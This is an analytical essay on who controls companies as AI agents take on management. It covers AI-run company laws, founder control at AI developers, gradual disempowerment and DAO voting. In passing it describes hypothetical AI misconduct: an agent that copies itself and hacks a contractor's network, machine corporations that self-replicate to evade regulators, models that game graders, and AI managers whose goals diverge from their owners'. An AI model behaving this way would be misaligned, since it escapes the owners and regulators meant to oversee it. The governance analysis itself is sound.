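Argentina may go further. In June 2026 President Javier Milei called for "non-human corporations" run entirely by AI agents (Landymore, 2026, *Argentina Moves to Legalize "Non-Human Corporations" Run by AI*). By early July the government had sent Congress a bill that would let such a company hold assets and sign contracts without human shareholders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, notes that even the most autonomous version needs humans in two roles. A legal representative must carry out any act that requires a person's signature, and a promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation.

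Argentina would thus make a human pay some of the company's early debts, whereas Delaware would shield the owner from most debts. But if an Argentine company had no shareholders, nobody would have an owner's right to retrain its agent, collect its profits or close it. The legal representative could refuse to sign documents, but that would block only a few of the company's acts.

Some American states may already allow a company without an owner. In 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described how to create one. A founder forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a computer system decides. The founder transfers the system and some money to the company, then resigns. The agreement still binds the company, so the software controls it even though the law does not treat software as a person.

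The resignation is the weak step because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has no members for some period, often 90 days. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule in some states. In a variant, two LLCs own each other so that neither lacks a member. A judge might reject either arrangement. In *Human Indignity*, Yampolskiy (2018) agrees that current corporate law offers AI a route to legal personhood and worries about artificial entities exploiting legal loopholes.

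Delaware's draft blocks Bayern's route for AICs, because an AIC dissolves when it has no member and the operating agreement cannot change that. However, the member may itself be an LLC, and the draft does not require a human to own or manage that LLC. The committee could reject such an applicant during the trial, but a permanent version would need a rule requiring a human at the top of the ownership chain.

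### The case for giving an AI agent a company

John Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez defend the bill in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the AIC with the state. The two argue that a ban would fail and would drive AI businesses offshore, beyond the reach of any court. If an agent has to act through a registered company, people can trace what it does and have somebody to sue.

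People can already sue those who use AI, though. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). An AIC would give victims a new defendant but protect its owner, so victims would be worse off if the AIC had little money. Fasken reports that critics call the AIC a "solution in search of a problem". *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that AI can take part in commerce without legal personhood, which it warns could let humans "hide behind synthetic fronts". In an experiment running since April, an AI agent called Luna has managed stock, prices and hiring at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, without needing an AIC.

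*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a problem that a special type of company might solve. In its opening example, an agent asked to speed up a home internet connection makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents broke into a defence contractor's network. Nobody can work out which agent did it or who should be held responsible.

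Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which AI agents run and identifiable humans own. Every legal act by an A-corp needs a secure digital certificate unique to that company. The owner gives the certificate to a senior AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other agents. A court could then trace any certified act to a human owner, a link they call *thin* identity.

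They also want *thick* identity, meaning a stable unit with consistent goals that the law can punish. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, and they hold both through the A-corp. A senior agent therefore has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and A-corps that choose badly run out of money. An A-corp that could lose its assets in a lawsuit will take precautions, even if none of its agents cares about the law.

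Thin identity would help both owners and victims, and Delaware could add it to the AIC fairly easily by requiring such certificates and the names of the humans behind each member. Thick identity is more worrying for an owner. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its senior AI managers, which may differ from the owner's. An agent that protects the company's money for its own projects would be deterred by the threat of a fine but would still be a bad steward of the owner's capital. An AIC's member could at least pay itself the profits, because the draft lets the member as well as the agent decide on a distribution.

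### An accountable human in every company

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, oppose companies that consist only of machines. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that Delaware's plan would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation, and that such rights gradually lead to a loss of human power. At least four states prohibit AI personhood, but Markovic's summary of the paper notes that these bans would not cover a *machine corporation*, because in law it is an ordinary company run by software.

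Hoel and Aguirre object mainly that such a company has nobody to imprison. At worst it faces a fine or dissolution, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Dissolution is also a weak threat, since software can copy itself. They imagine thousands of machine corporations that register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the others file lawsuits, take over its assets and set up replacements. Prosecutors would also have trouble proving what a company intended if the evidence lay in millions of pages of an AI's reasoning.

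Delaware's draft deals with the last problem quite well. It presumes that an agent knows any fact it holds or can derive, and that it intended any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. The draft also makes copying harder, at least during the trial, because the committee must approve every AIC and each needs its own capital. None of this would apply to a company in the Marshall Islands, and Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how far one country could restrict another country's companies.

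Markovic reports that they want every company to have a known person who can actually direct it and who answers for its conduct. They also propose a national registry that would tie each AI agent to a human supervisor. The draft partly meets these proposals because the AIC's member representative is a named human, but it gives the representative no duty to supervise the agent and no liability for what the agent does.

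Hoel and Aguirre concede that they do not know how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. The delivery company could name one employee for all 200 AICs, who would have about nine hours a year for each. Limiting how many companies one person may answer for would make the role harder to fake. With a limit of ten, the company would need 20 people, each with about 180 hours a year per AIC and the power to stop its agent. The parent's shareholders would then at least know whom to ask about Denver, at a cost of a few million dollars a year in salaries.

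## SpaceX, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic: control that public shareholders do not hold

Shareholders can vote only at companies that have sold them voting shares. America has far fewer listed companies than it had in the 1990s, and several leading AI developers stayed private until they were very large. When two of them listed in 2026, their founders kept enough votes to outvote all other shareholders on almost any question. Companies run by AI managers would probably rent their models from developers like these, so it matters who can remove the developers' leaders.

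### Why fewer companies list

*The U.S. Listing Gap* (2017), by Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz, counted 8,025 companies on American exchanges in 1996 and 4,102 in 2012, fewer than in 1975. It estimated that the United States had far fewer listed companies than a country with its wealth and legal institutions would normally have. Counts for the mid-2020s are still roughly 4,000, varying by several hundred depending on which companies are included.

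About 54% of the gap came from companies that never listed. The rest came from companies that delisted, mostly because another company bought them. Stricter regulation after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s cannot be the main cause, because the decline began years earlier. Companies of every size became less likely to list, especially small ones. Xiaohui Gao, Jay Ritter and Zhongyan Zhu suggested in 2013 that a small company can often earn more by selling itself to a large one than by growing alone.

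Companies also need the stock market less. Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa argued in 2020 that a 1996 law made it much easier for start-ups, and the funds that back them, to raise money privately. A 2012 law then let companies have up to 2,000 shareholders, instead of 500, before they had to publish accounts. As a result, companies now list as mature businesses, some of them already among the largest in the market, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Closing the Representation Gap*. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic 2026).

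Private investors can negotiate their terms with a company, while buyers in a public offering have to accept the company's terms or stay out. Before Anthropic listed, for example, its private backers, who held preferred shares, elected one of its seven directors.

### Who can remove whom

SpaceX went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic completed its offering on 20 November. OpenAI is still private, although Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, described it and Anthropic as racing to list.

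| Company | Listed? | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Since June 2026 | Elon Musk | Nobody else, while he holds most of the Class B shares |
| Meta | Since 2012 | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody else, while he has most of the votes |
| OpenAI | No | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's own board |
| Anthropic | Since November 2026 | A trust (four seats) and the co-founders (three) | The trustees choose one another; the founders' power ends when most of them have left |

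SpaceX and Meta both have *dual-class shares*, which give some owners more votes per share than others. If one class has $k$ votes per share and the other has one, the holders of the first class have a majority once they own more than

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

of the company. With ten votes per share, which both companies use, that is about 9.1%.

### SpaceX

Before the offering, Musk owned far more of SpaceX than he needed for control. He had 12.3% of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). Those numbers imply that he owned about half the company.

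Musk would keep control of SpaceX even if he sold much of his stock. Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Council of Institutional Investors wrote in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter of protest to the company, that they keep this right as long as a single Class B share exists. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. In another letter, described by Fortune (2026), the overseers of several investment funds pointed out that Musk can lose his job only if he votes for his own removal.

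The planned bylaws also restricted lawsuits. Almost every shareholder dispute would go to a Texas business court or, failing that, to arbitration. Shareholders could not bring class actions or ask for a jury.

The Council of Institutional Investors also warned that SpaceX's plan for early insider sales would make it harder for investors to sue over a misleading prospectus. Investors misled by a prospectus have a strong claim under federal law, but only if they can trace their shares to the offering. Insiders normally wait 180 days before selling, so for six months nearly every share on the market comes from the offering. SpaceX planned to let many insiders sell part of their holdings within two or three months, after which most buyers could no longer prove where their shares came from.

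SpaceX also planned to free Musk from any duty not to compete with it, though it does business with his other companies. One of its projects with Tesla is Macrohard, which Musk has described as an attempt to reproduce a software company entirely with AI. If Macrohard works, Musk will control both the AI managers and the company that owns them, and public shareholders will be unable to change either by voting.

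### Meta's vote without its founder

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, but nearly all his shares carry ten votes each. UAO Research (2026), which writes for large investors, puts his share of the votes at about 61%. It reports that all ten shareholder proposals failed at Meta's meeting on 27 May 2026, and that the AI governance proposal with the most support won about 27% of the vote.

That looks like a heavy defeat. But if every share voted and Zuckerberg voted against, the support came entirely from the other 39% of the votes:

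$$\frac{27\%}{100\% - 61\%} \approx 69\%$$

More than two-thirds of the votes that Zuckerberg did not control were in favour. The true figure is probably higher, because some other shareholders will not have voted. If they cast only 80% of their votes, Zuckerberg had about 66% of all votes cast, and support among the other votes cast was about 80%.

UAO Research concludes that majority support for AI-governance proposals is still years away, but at Meta they already seem to have it if the founder's votes are excluded. Investors don't like all such proposals, though. In April, one about AI bias won only 2.4% of the vote at IBM, where no founder's votes lowered the total.

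The same arithmetic applies to Meta's twelve directors, who each won at least 82% of the vote. If the least popular won exactly 82%, about 46% of the outside votes went against that director. Zuckerberg's votes also make it harder for shareholders to resubmit defeated proposals. A proposal that has been defeated repeatedly must have won 25% of the vote to be resubmitted, which at Meta is about 64% of the outside votes.

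### OpenAI and the weakness of a legal power

A board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may still be unable to make the dismissal last. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors protested. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the firing (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

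OpenAI turned its business into a *public benefit corporation* in October 2025. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the equity but can appoint and remove every director. Microsoft held a similar stake after the restructuring but had no right to appoint or remove directors.

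The foundation's safety committee can block a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. That is more power than the shareholders of most companies have over any product. But Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule plans they had helped to approve. Two of the exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the arrangement better than earlier proposals but thinks directors may find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". She also notes that outsiders can learn little about how well it works, because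 OpenAI does not have to publish much.

If AI had done most of OpenAI's work in 2023, a staff walkout would have been a weaker threat, and the board might have kept Altman out. The board would then have needed to be sure that the AI would take instructions from his replacement.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly own a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors.

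The founders' voting power has little to do with what they own. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund. Together these figures imply that the founders own

$$\frac{7 \times 240\text{m}}{846.8\text{m} \div 0.05} \approx 10\%$$

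Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, both in non-voting shares, though Google also has contracts with Anthropic that give it other kinds of influence.

Public shareholders can decide a general vote only when most of the founders cannot agree. The founders' Class F share then follows the split among the ordinary shares, a form of mirror voting. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

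*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no power over strategy or daily management. The trust has to work through the directors it elects. It has five seats for trustees, one of which was empty at the time of the offering. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors.

An empty seat on the company's board can matter more. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, reports that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four board seats. That left six directors, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others until the trust filled the fourth seat. The post also complains that the agreement governing the trust was not public, so outsiders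 could not tell what else might limit the trustees.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust if they had the employees' support. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, and the trust to take over then. He thinks the trustees look well suited to governing a company but less suited to judging AI safety. They currently include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a physicist and the head of a national security think tank.

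When the founders' share disappears, Anthropic will start electing only a third of its directors each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The same arrangement kept Airgas's board in power after it lost an election. Public shareholders would then have more votes but would need longer to use them, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

The public purpose in Anthropic's charter is not much easier to enforce. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance the interests properly, and at a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by one of Anthropic's models could sue on other grounds, but not for breach of this balancing duty.

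### How dual-class companies age

About 41% of the American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to data from Ritter that Lichtenberg reports. Since 1980, shares in dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those in single-class technology companies have lagged by 2.4 points.

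Investors will accept weak voting rights in a company they badly want to own, so dual-class founders may have had better companies to begin with. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder's judgment gets worse.

Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018) that dual-class companies had higher valuations than similar single-class companies when they listed, but that the advantage tended to disappear within six to nine years. In *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2018), Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found that young dual-class companies were at least as efficient as others, but that older ones had lower profit margins and innovated less than single-class companies of the same age.

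One likely reason is that founders sell or give away shares over time but keep their votes. Suppose a company's founders want a project that would cost shareholders $10 billion. If they owned 10% of the shares, they would lose $1 billion themselves, which might be enough to stop them, but with 2% they would lose only $200 million.

The Council of Institutional Investors wants unequal voting rights to end within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them, and this evidence supports that position quite well. SpaceX's filings contained no time limit. The founders' share at Anthropic ends only when most of them have gone. Individual companies can differ from the average, though. Meta's shares were worth many times their 2012 offer price after more than a decade under Zuckerberg's control.

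### Delaware and Texas

Wherever they do business, American companies can choose which state's law governs relations between their shareholders and directors. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, soon after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay award at Tesla. Tesla followed that June. Coinbase, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange, later moved to Texas too, and Dropbox, Roblox and The Trade Desk moved to Nevada.

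Delaware responded in March 2025 with SB 21, which narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder and shareholders' right to inspect records. It also made deals between a company and its controller easier to defend in court. In 2024 Delaware's Supreme Court had confirmed that such a deal avoided close review only if both an independent committee and a majority of the unconflicted shareholders approved it. Under SB 21 either approval is enough unless the controller is taking the company private, so most deals with a controller can now avoid close review without a vote of the other shareholders.

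Two months later, Texas went further and let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before suing on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted that limit almost immediately. The investor who challenged Musk's 2018 award had owned nine shares. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion. Few investors other than the founder and the largest fund managers would own that much, and those managers have little reason to sue.

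The thresholds for proposals are easier to meet. The Council of Institutional Investors objected that SpaceX would require a shareholder to hold 3% of the votes, but New Space Economy (2026) reports that $1 million of stock would also qualify, as the Texas statute allows. A pension fund could easily hold that much, but it would also have to solicit holders of 67% of the votes, which it could not do without asking Musk.

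### Does insulation make an AI developer safer?

Anthropic's structure is based on the reasonable fear that investors might push a company to release a dangerous model too soon. If delaying a model for six months would cost $20 billion in profits, shareholders with no other investments would have a strong reason to vote against the delay, even if most of the danger is to other people.

But many shareholders own nearly everything else. Suppose the delay would also prevent a 1% chance of an accident that would cost other companies $5 trillion. A fund with 5% of every company would lose $1 billion from the delay and avoid an expected loss of

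$$5\% \times 1\% \times \$5{,}000 \text{ billion} = \$2.5 \text{ billion}$$

It should therefore favour the delay. A founder who owned 10% of the developer and nothing else would lose $2 billion from the delay. The founder might still choose to wait, out of concern for other people, and an index manager might not bother to do this calculation. But insulating a developer from its shareholders also removes the votes of investors with a financial reason to be careful.

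Insulation from shareholder votes also protects a founder's mistakes. In October 2022 Altimeter, an investment firm, published a letter asking Meta to cut its staff costs and limit its spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. Meta's shares had lost more than half their value that year. In November Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts, but the virtual-reality division kept losing well over $10 billion a year. A falling share price can evidently influence a founder who cannot lose a vote, perhaps because staff are paid partly in shares, but it did not make Zuckerberg give up the project he cared about most.

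The share price might not react to a bad decision about a model's safety until it was too late, so somebody would need the power to overrule the people in charge. At SpaceX and Meta, that power rests with the founder, whose own decision might be the bad one. Anthropic's trust can replace most of the company's board, and OpenAI's foundation can replace all of its board, so both companies have an internal check. Neither company lets outsiders replace the people who run the trust or the foundation. State attorneys general come closest to providing an outside check, because OpenAI accepted conditions from California's in 2025, but they would need to learn of a problem before they could act.

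Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that selecting five trustees for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He could not find any rule in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly gives the board the final say over whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic could easily publish such a rule, which would let outsiders see afterwards who had made the decision.

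### What index funds have to buy

An active investor who dislikes these arrangements can refuse to buy the shares, but an index fund must buy them once the company joins its index. Chief Investment Officer notes that index providers can use fast-track rules to add large new companies early, because an index without them would represent the market poorly.

An index fund's first purchase is usually small, because most indexes count only shares that trade freely. Investors bought 1.127 billion Anthropic shares in the public offering, worth about $100 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. If the index counted only those shares and were worth $70 trillion in total, a saver with $100,000 in the fund would own about $143 of Anthropic. The fund would have to buy more as insiders sold their holdings to the public.

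Index providers could refuse to admit companies whose shares carry unequal votes. S&P Dow Jones Indices barred such companies from joining the S&P 500 in 2017 but dropped the rule in 2023. Exclusion also has a downside for savers, because their index funds miss the growth of the companies left out.

Index funds' obligation to buy also weakens a defence of competition between states. In 1977 the law professor Ralph Winter answered critics who saw a race to the bottom by arguing that investors would pay less for shares with weak legal rights, so founders would choose states that protected shareholders. His argument depends on buyers who can refuse or bargain. Active investors still do both, but as index funds own more of the market, a founder is likely to lose less on the share price by keeping all the votes.

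## Would a fully automated firm still answer to its human owners?

In a *fully automated firm*, AI systems would do all the managing and all the work, and humans would only own or oversee it. No large company works this way yet, so the evidence on whether shareholders could control one is indirect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, makes the best-known argument that they could not. They expect people to lose influence over the economy, culture and government little by little, without any AI system rebelling. The paper covers more than companies, but most of its argument applies to shareholders.

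### How shareholders could keep their rights and lose control

Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and consent, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need may have mattered more than votes or boycotts. Dependence on staff can even override a legal right, as when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and the threat of a staff walkout helped bring him back. AI agents would be unlikely to make such a threat.

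The evidence for this step comes mainly from governments. Those that depend on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and many of them answer to their citizens less. Researchers dispute how general this is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that oil did not usually make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil had made countries less democratic since about 1980, after many governments had nationalised their oil. An established company resembles an oil state in that it pays for most of its investment out of profits and seldom needs new money from shareholders. AI developers are an exception for now, since they need tens of billions of dollars for computing.

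Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reward companies for delegating to AI and those that insist on close human oversight to fall behind, but they don't measure how large the disadvantage would be. It would surely vary. An online shop would lose sales if a manager had to approve every price change, whereas a company planning a factory loses little by waiting a week for its board. Directors could therefore keep making the large, slow decisions without putting the company far behind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that the pressure will begin before AI works alone, when people compete against teams of humans and AI. If the most successful teams are those that follow the AI's suggestions without much thought, a company could stop using human judgment even while it still employs many people.

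Owners would then lose the skill to judge what AI does for them. This is mostly an assumption, though there is some evidence from other work. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics found that after doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel, they found growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. Most small shareholders have no comparable skill to lose. The loss would fall on analysts, directors and the stewardship staff of large investors, on whom the others depend. (Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates such a decline, but the model assumes the loss of skill that it would need to prove.)

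If all this happened, shareholders' formal rights would give them little control over the firm. They could still replace the directors, but neither they nor the new directors would know what to tell the AI manager to do differently. This conclusion is deduced from the earlier steps, so it is only as strong as they are. A right can survive in name alone, as the British monarchy shows. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say over tax. However, kings lost most of their power through civil war and deposition, so they knew they were losing it.

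### Why the aristocracy lost its place

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) uses the history of Europe's landowners to argue against the view that humans will stay in charge simply because they will own the machines. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed a lot of capital. Yet within one or two centuries, the landowners had become minor figures or irrelevant.

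One reason Millidge gives is that growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, whose owners had often started with a small loan. The landowners would have had to invest in everything new, which is hard to do even today. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman could buy a direct stake in the AI company xAI, but Americans could not buy one through their workplace pension accounts. Index funds also didn't hold Anthropic while it was private.

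Another reason is that owners can charge full value for an asset only if they know what it is worth to its user. Suppose a field would earn a farmer £100 a year and a mill owner £1,000. A landlord who understands only farming asks £150, and the mill owner keeps £850 a year to invest elsewhere. Millidge expects value to pass from human owners to AI agents in the same way. If the original owners permanently lost 1% of their share in each round of investment, the fraction left after $n$ rounds would be $0.99^n$, which falls below a half after 69 rounds. Finally, managers know much more about a company than its investors do, and Millidge expects AI to widen that gap.

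The comparison has a serious flaw. The mill owner was a person, and the law let him keep the £850 and buy land with it. An AI system has no such right unless someone grants it one. Landowners' position also weakened for reasons unconnected with the new factories, such as cheap foreign grain, inheritance taxes and the extension of the vote.

European nobles did not all become poor, either. In the discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader objected that the nobles' heirs are still very rich on average. Another replied that hardly any of the old landowning class still lives on rent. Both could be right, but neither point shows who is in control. The Duke of Westminster's family is still very rich, but the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911. Millidge himself expects many human owners to grow much richer while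 their share of the economy shrinks.

### What owners could rely on instead of understanding

Heirs and pensioners have long owned companies they don't understand. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* admits to knowing little about what the companies in their portfolio do, but still considers shares one of the best investments available. On this view, AI-run companies would pay most of their surplus to shareholders, as companies do now. Critics can answer that idle owners depend on activist funds, journalists and prosecutors to watch the managers, who also fear losing money or going to prison. Owners benefit from this scrutiny even if they ignore it. If AI took over most of the watching as well, idle owners would have no human experts left to rely on. The commenter's argument is therefore convincing about dividends, at least while the law protects them, but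 not about control, because idle owners have never had much of it.

An AI manager is also easier to record, test and replace than a human one. Owners could restore last year's version of an AI manager, for example, which they can't do with a human chief executive. This is a real advantage for owners, but Kulveit and colleagues respond mainly that AI will do too much, too quickly, for people to check closely. Models that have learned to produce what graders reward may also do well in tests without being trustworthy. Even a good test catches only what somebody thought to test for. An auditor could establish that an AI manager doesn't lie or break the law, and still miss that 50 such managers, each following its instructions, were together moving the economy in a direction their owners would not have chosen.

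AI could give every owner their own expert. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson expects AI to invest people's capital for them and tell them truthfully what is in their interests. Such a steward could also vote on behalf of small shareholders at almost no cost. But owners may not ask it for what they need. Suppose a saver tells the steward to get the best return and not to bother them. One year a company proposes to drop the outside tests of its AI manager, which would raise profits by 0.2%. The steward follows the saver's instructions by voting in favour, and does so again the next year when it votes to end human approval of large contracts.

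Another commenter in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. A developer could build a steward that insists on warning its owner, but then the developer's judgment would be steering the owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) suggests that owners might hand even "big-picture monitoring" of a company to machines. AI would then both run and monitor the company, and the humans would see only the returns.

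### Would faithful AI solve the problem?

The most important reply is that the danger largely disappears if AI systems faithfully serve the people they work for. A commenter on Millidge's essay argues that aristocrats would have kept their place through the Industrial Revolution if the share of industrialists and workers wholly devoted to enriching them had matched their share of the capital. Davidson asks why competition would lead AI systems to own anything, since a human owner can let AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. He guesses that a future in which faithful AI still leaves all humans without power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among a few humans or a catastrophe caused by unfaithful AI.

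Critics can ask whom the AI would serve. A company's AI manager would follow the board's instructions, and the board's interests might differ from those of a saver who owns the company through an index fund. The saver's own AI steward might be loyal to the saver but have much less computing power than the company's AI, and be able to influence the company only through a proxy vote.

Faithful AI can also make a conflict between owners worse. Suppose two rival companies must each decide whether to keep human approval of large decisions. Approval is slow, but it prevents some expensive accidents. One company's yearly profit depends on both choices:

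| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps approval | $100 million | $70 million |
| Company drops approval | $120 million | $90 million |

Dropping approval earns the company more whatever its rival does, so a faithful AI would recommend it to both sets of owners. If both followed that advice, each company would earn $90 million instead of $100 million. An index fund that owned all of both companies would prefer that both keep approval, because it would earn $200 million that way, compared with $190 million if one dropped it and $180 million if both did. But competition law limits what rivals may agree between themselves, and index managers have become wary of pressing companies to do anything, so a law requiring approval would work better.

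Davidson thinks governments would pass such laws, because there are few leading countries and companies, and truthful AI would warn their leaders of what was coming. He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is wiser and less selfish than people. That view is reasonable for someone who wants the best outcome, but it amounts to advising shareholders who want to stay in charge to give up that goal. He forecasts that power will be concentrated among a few humans, which wouldn't help most savers either.

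### When software carries out the vote

A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) gives its owners much stronger rights than shareholders have. The owners hold tokens that let them vote on how to run a blockchain project, usually a financial service. Programs called *smart contracts* hold the project's money, and in many DAOs they carry out whatever the voters approve, so no board can ignore the result. DAOs therefore show how owners use binding votes, but they can't show whether an AI manager would obey its owners, because humans still write the proposals and most of the code.

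Most token holders don't vote. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large DAOs, 36 of which require holders to register before voting. On average, holders had registered only 21% of the tokens that could have been eligible, and they don't vote all the tokens they register. By comparison, individual shareholders of American companies vote 28% of their shares. One reason for the low turnout is that many holders leave their tokens with an exchange or a lending service, which often can't pass on the votes. Savers who invest through an index fund similarly leave the voting to the fund.

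In 39 of the 48 DAOs, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that at Uniswap, a large token exchange, the biggest voter cast 46% of the votes on average between September 2020 and April 2022, although concentration was slowly falling. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites a study of 872 DAOs, which found that in 7.5% of them, the people who built or ran the project could usually decide votes by themselves.

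The clearest evidence about what owners want comes from three DAOs, Curve, Angle and Balancer, where many token holders have given up their votes to collect dividends without locking up their tokens themselves. Holders get the largest dividends and the most votes if they lock up their tokens, for up to four years at Curve and Angle. Intermediaries offer to lock the tokens for them and keep the votes, while the holder gets most of the dividends and a substitute token that can be sold at any time. Pahari and colleagues report that a single intermediary now controls 53% of the votes at Curve, 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer.

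Voters may also run out of attention. Tchuente (2026), in *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, studied 136 DAOs from 2020 to 2022. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, a 10% increase in proposals was associated with roughly 11% more active voters. Above that level, the same increase was associated with only about 6% more. In a typical quarter at a typical DAO, the three largest voters cast 89% of the votes.

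The exact limit is very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 2 to 34 proposals. The measure also counts anyone who voted at least once in the quarter, so it would level off anyway once most interested people had voted. Tchuente presents the results as descriptive and doesn't claim that extra proposals cause concentration. Still, an AI manager could make thousands of decisions a day, and voters who struggle with a few dozen proposals a quarter could not review many of them.

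### How $951 bought control of $8.5 million

Low turnout makes votes cheap to win. On 17 April 2022 an attacker took over Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency, using a *flash loan*, which is borrowed and repaid within one blockchain transaction, so the lender needs no collateral. A loan of about $1 billion gave the attacker a two-thirds majority, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs. Beanstalk's emergency procedure let a majority of that size pass a proposal once it was 24 hours old, and newly acquired tokens could vote immediately. In a single transaction the attacker borrowed the money, voted, and passed a proposal that drained the project's funds. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) puts the loss at $182 million.

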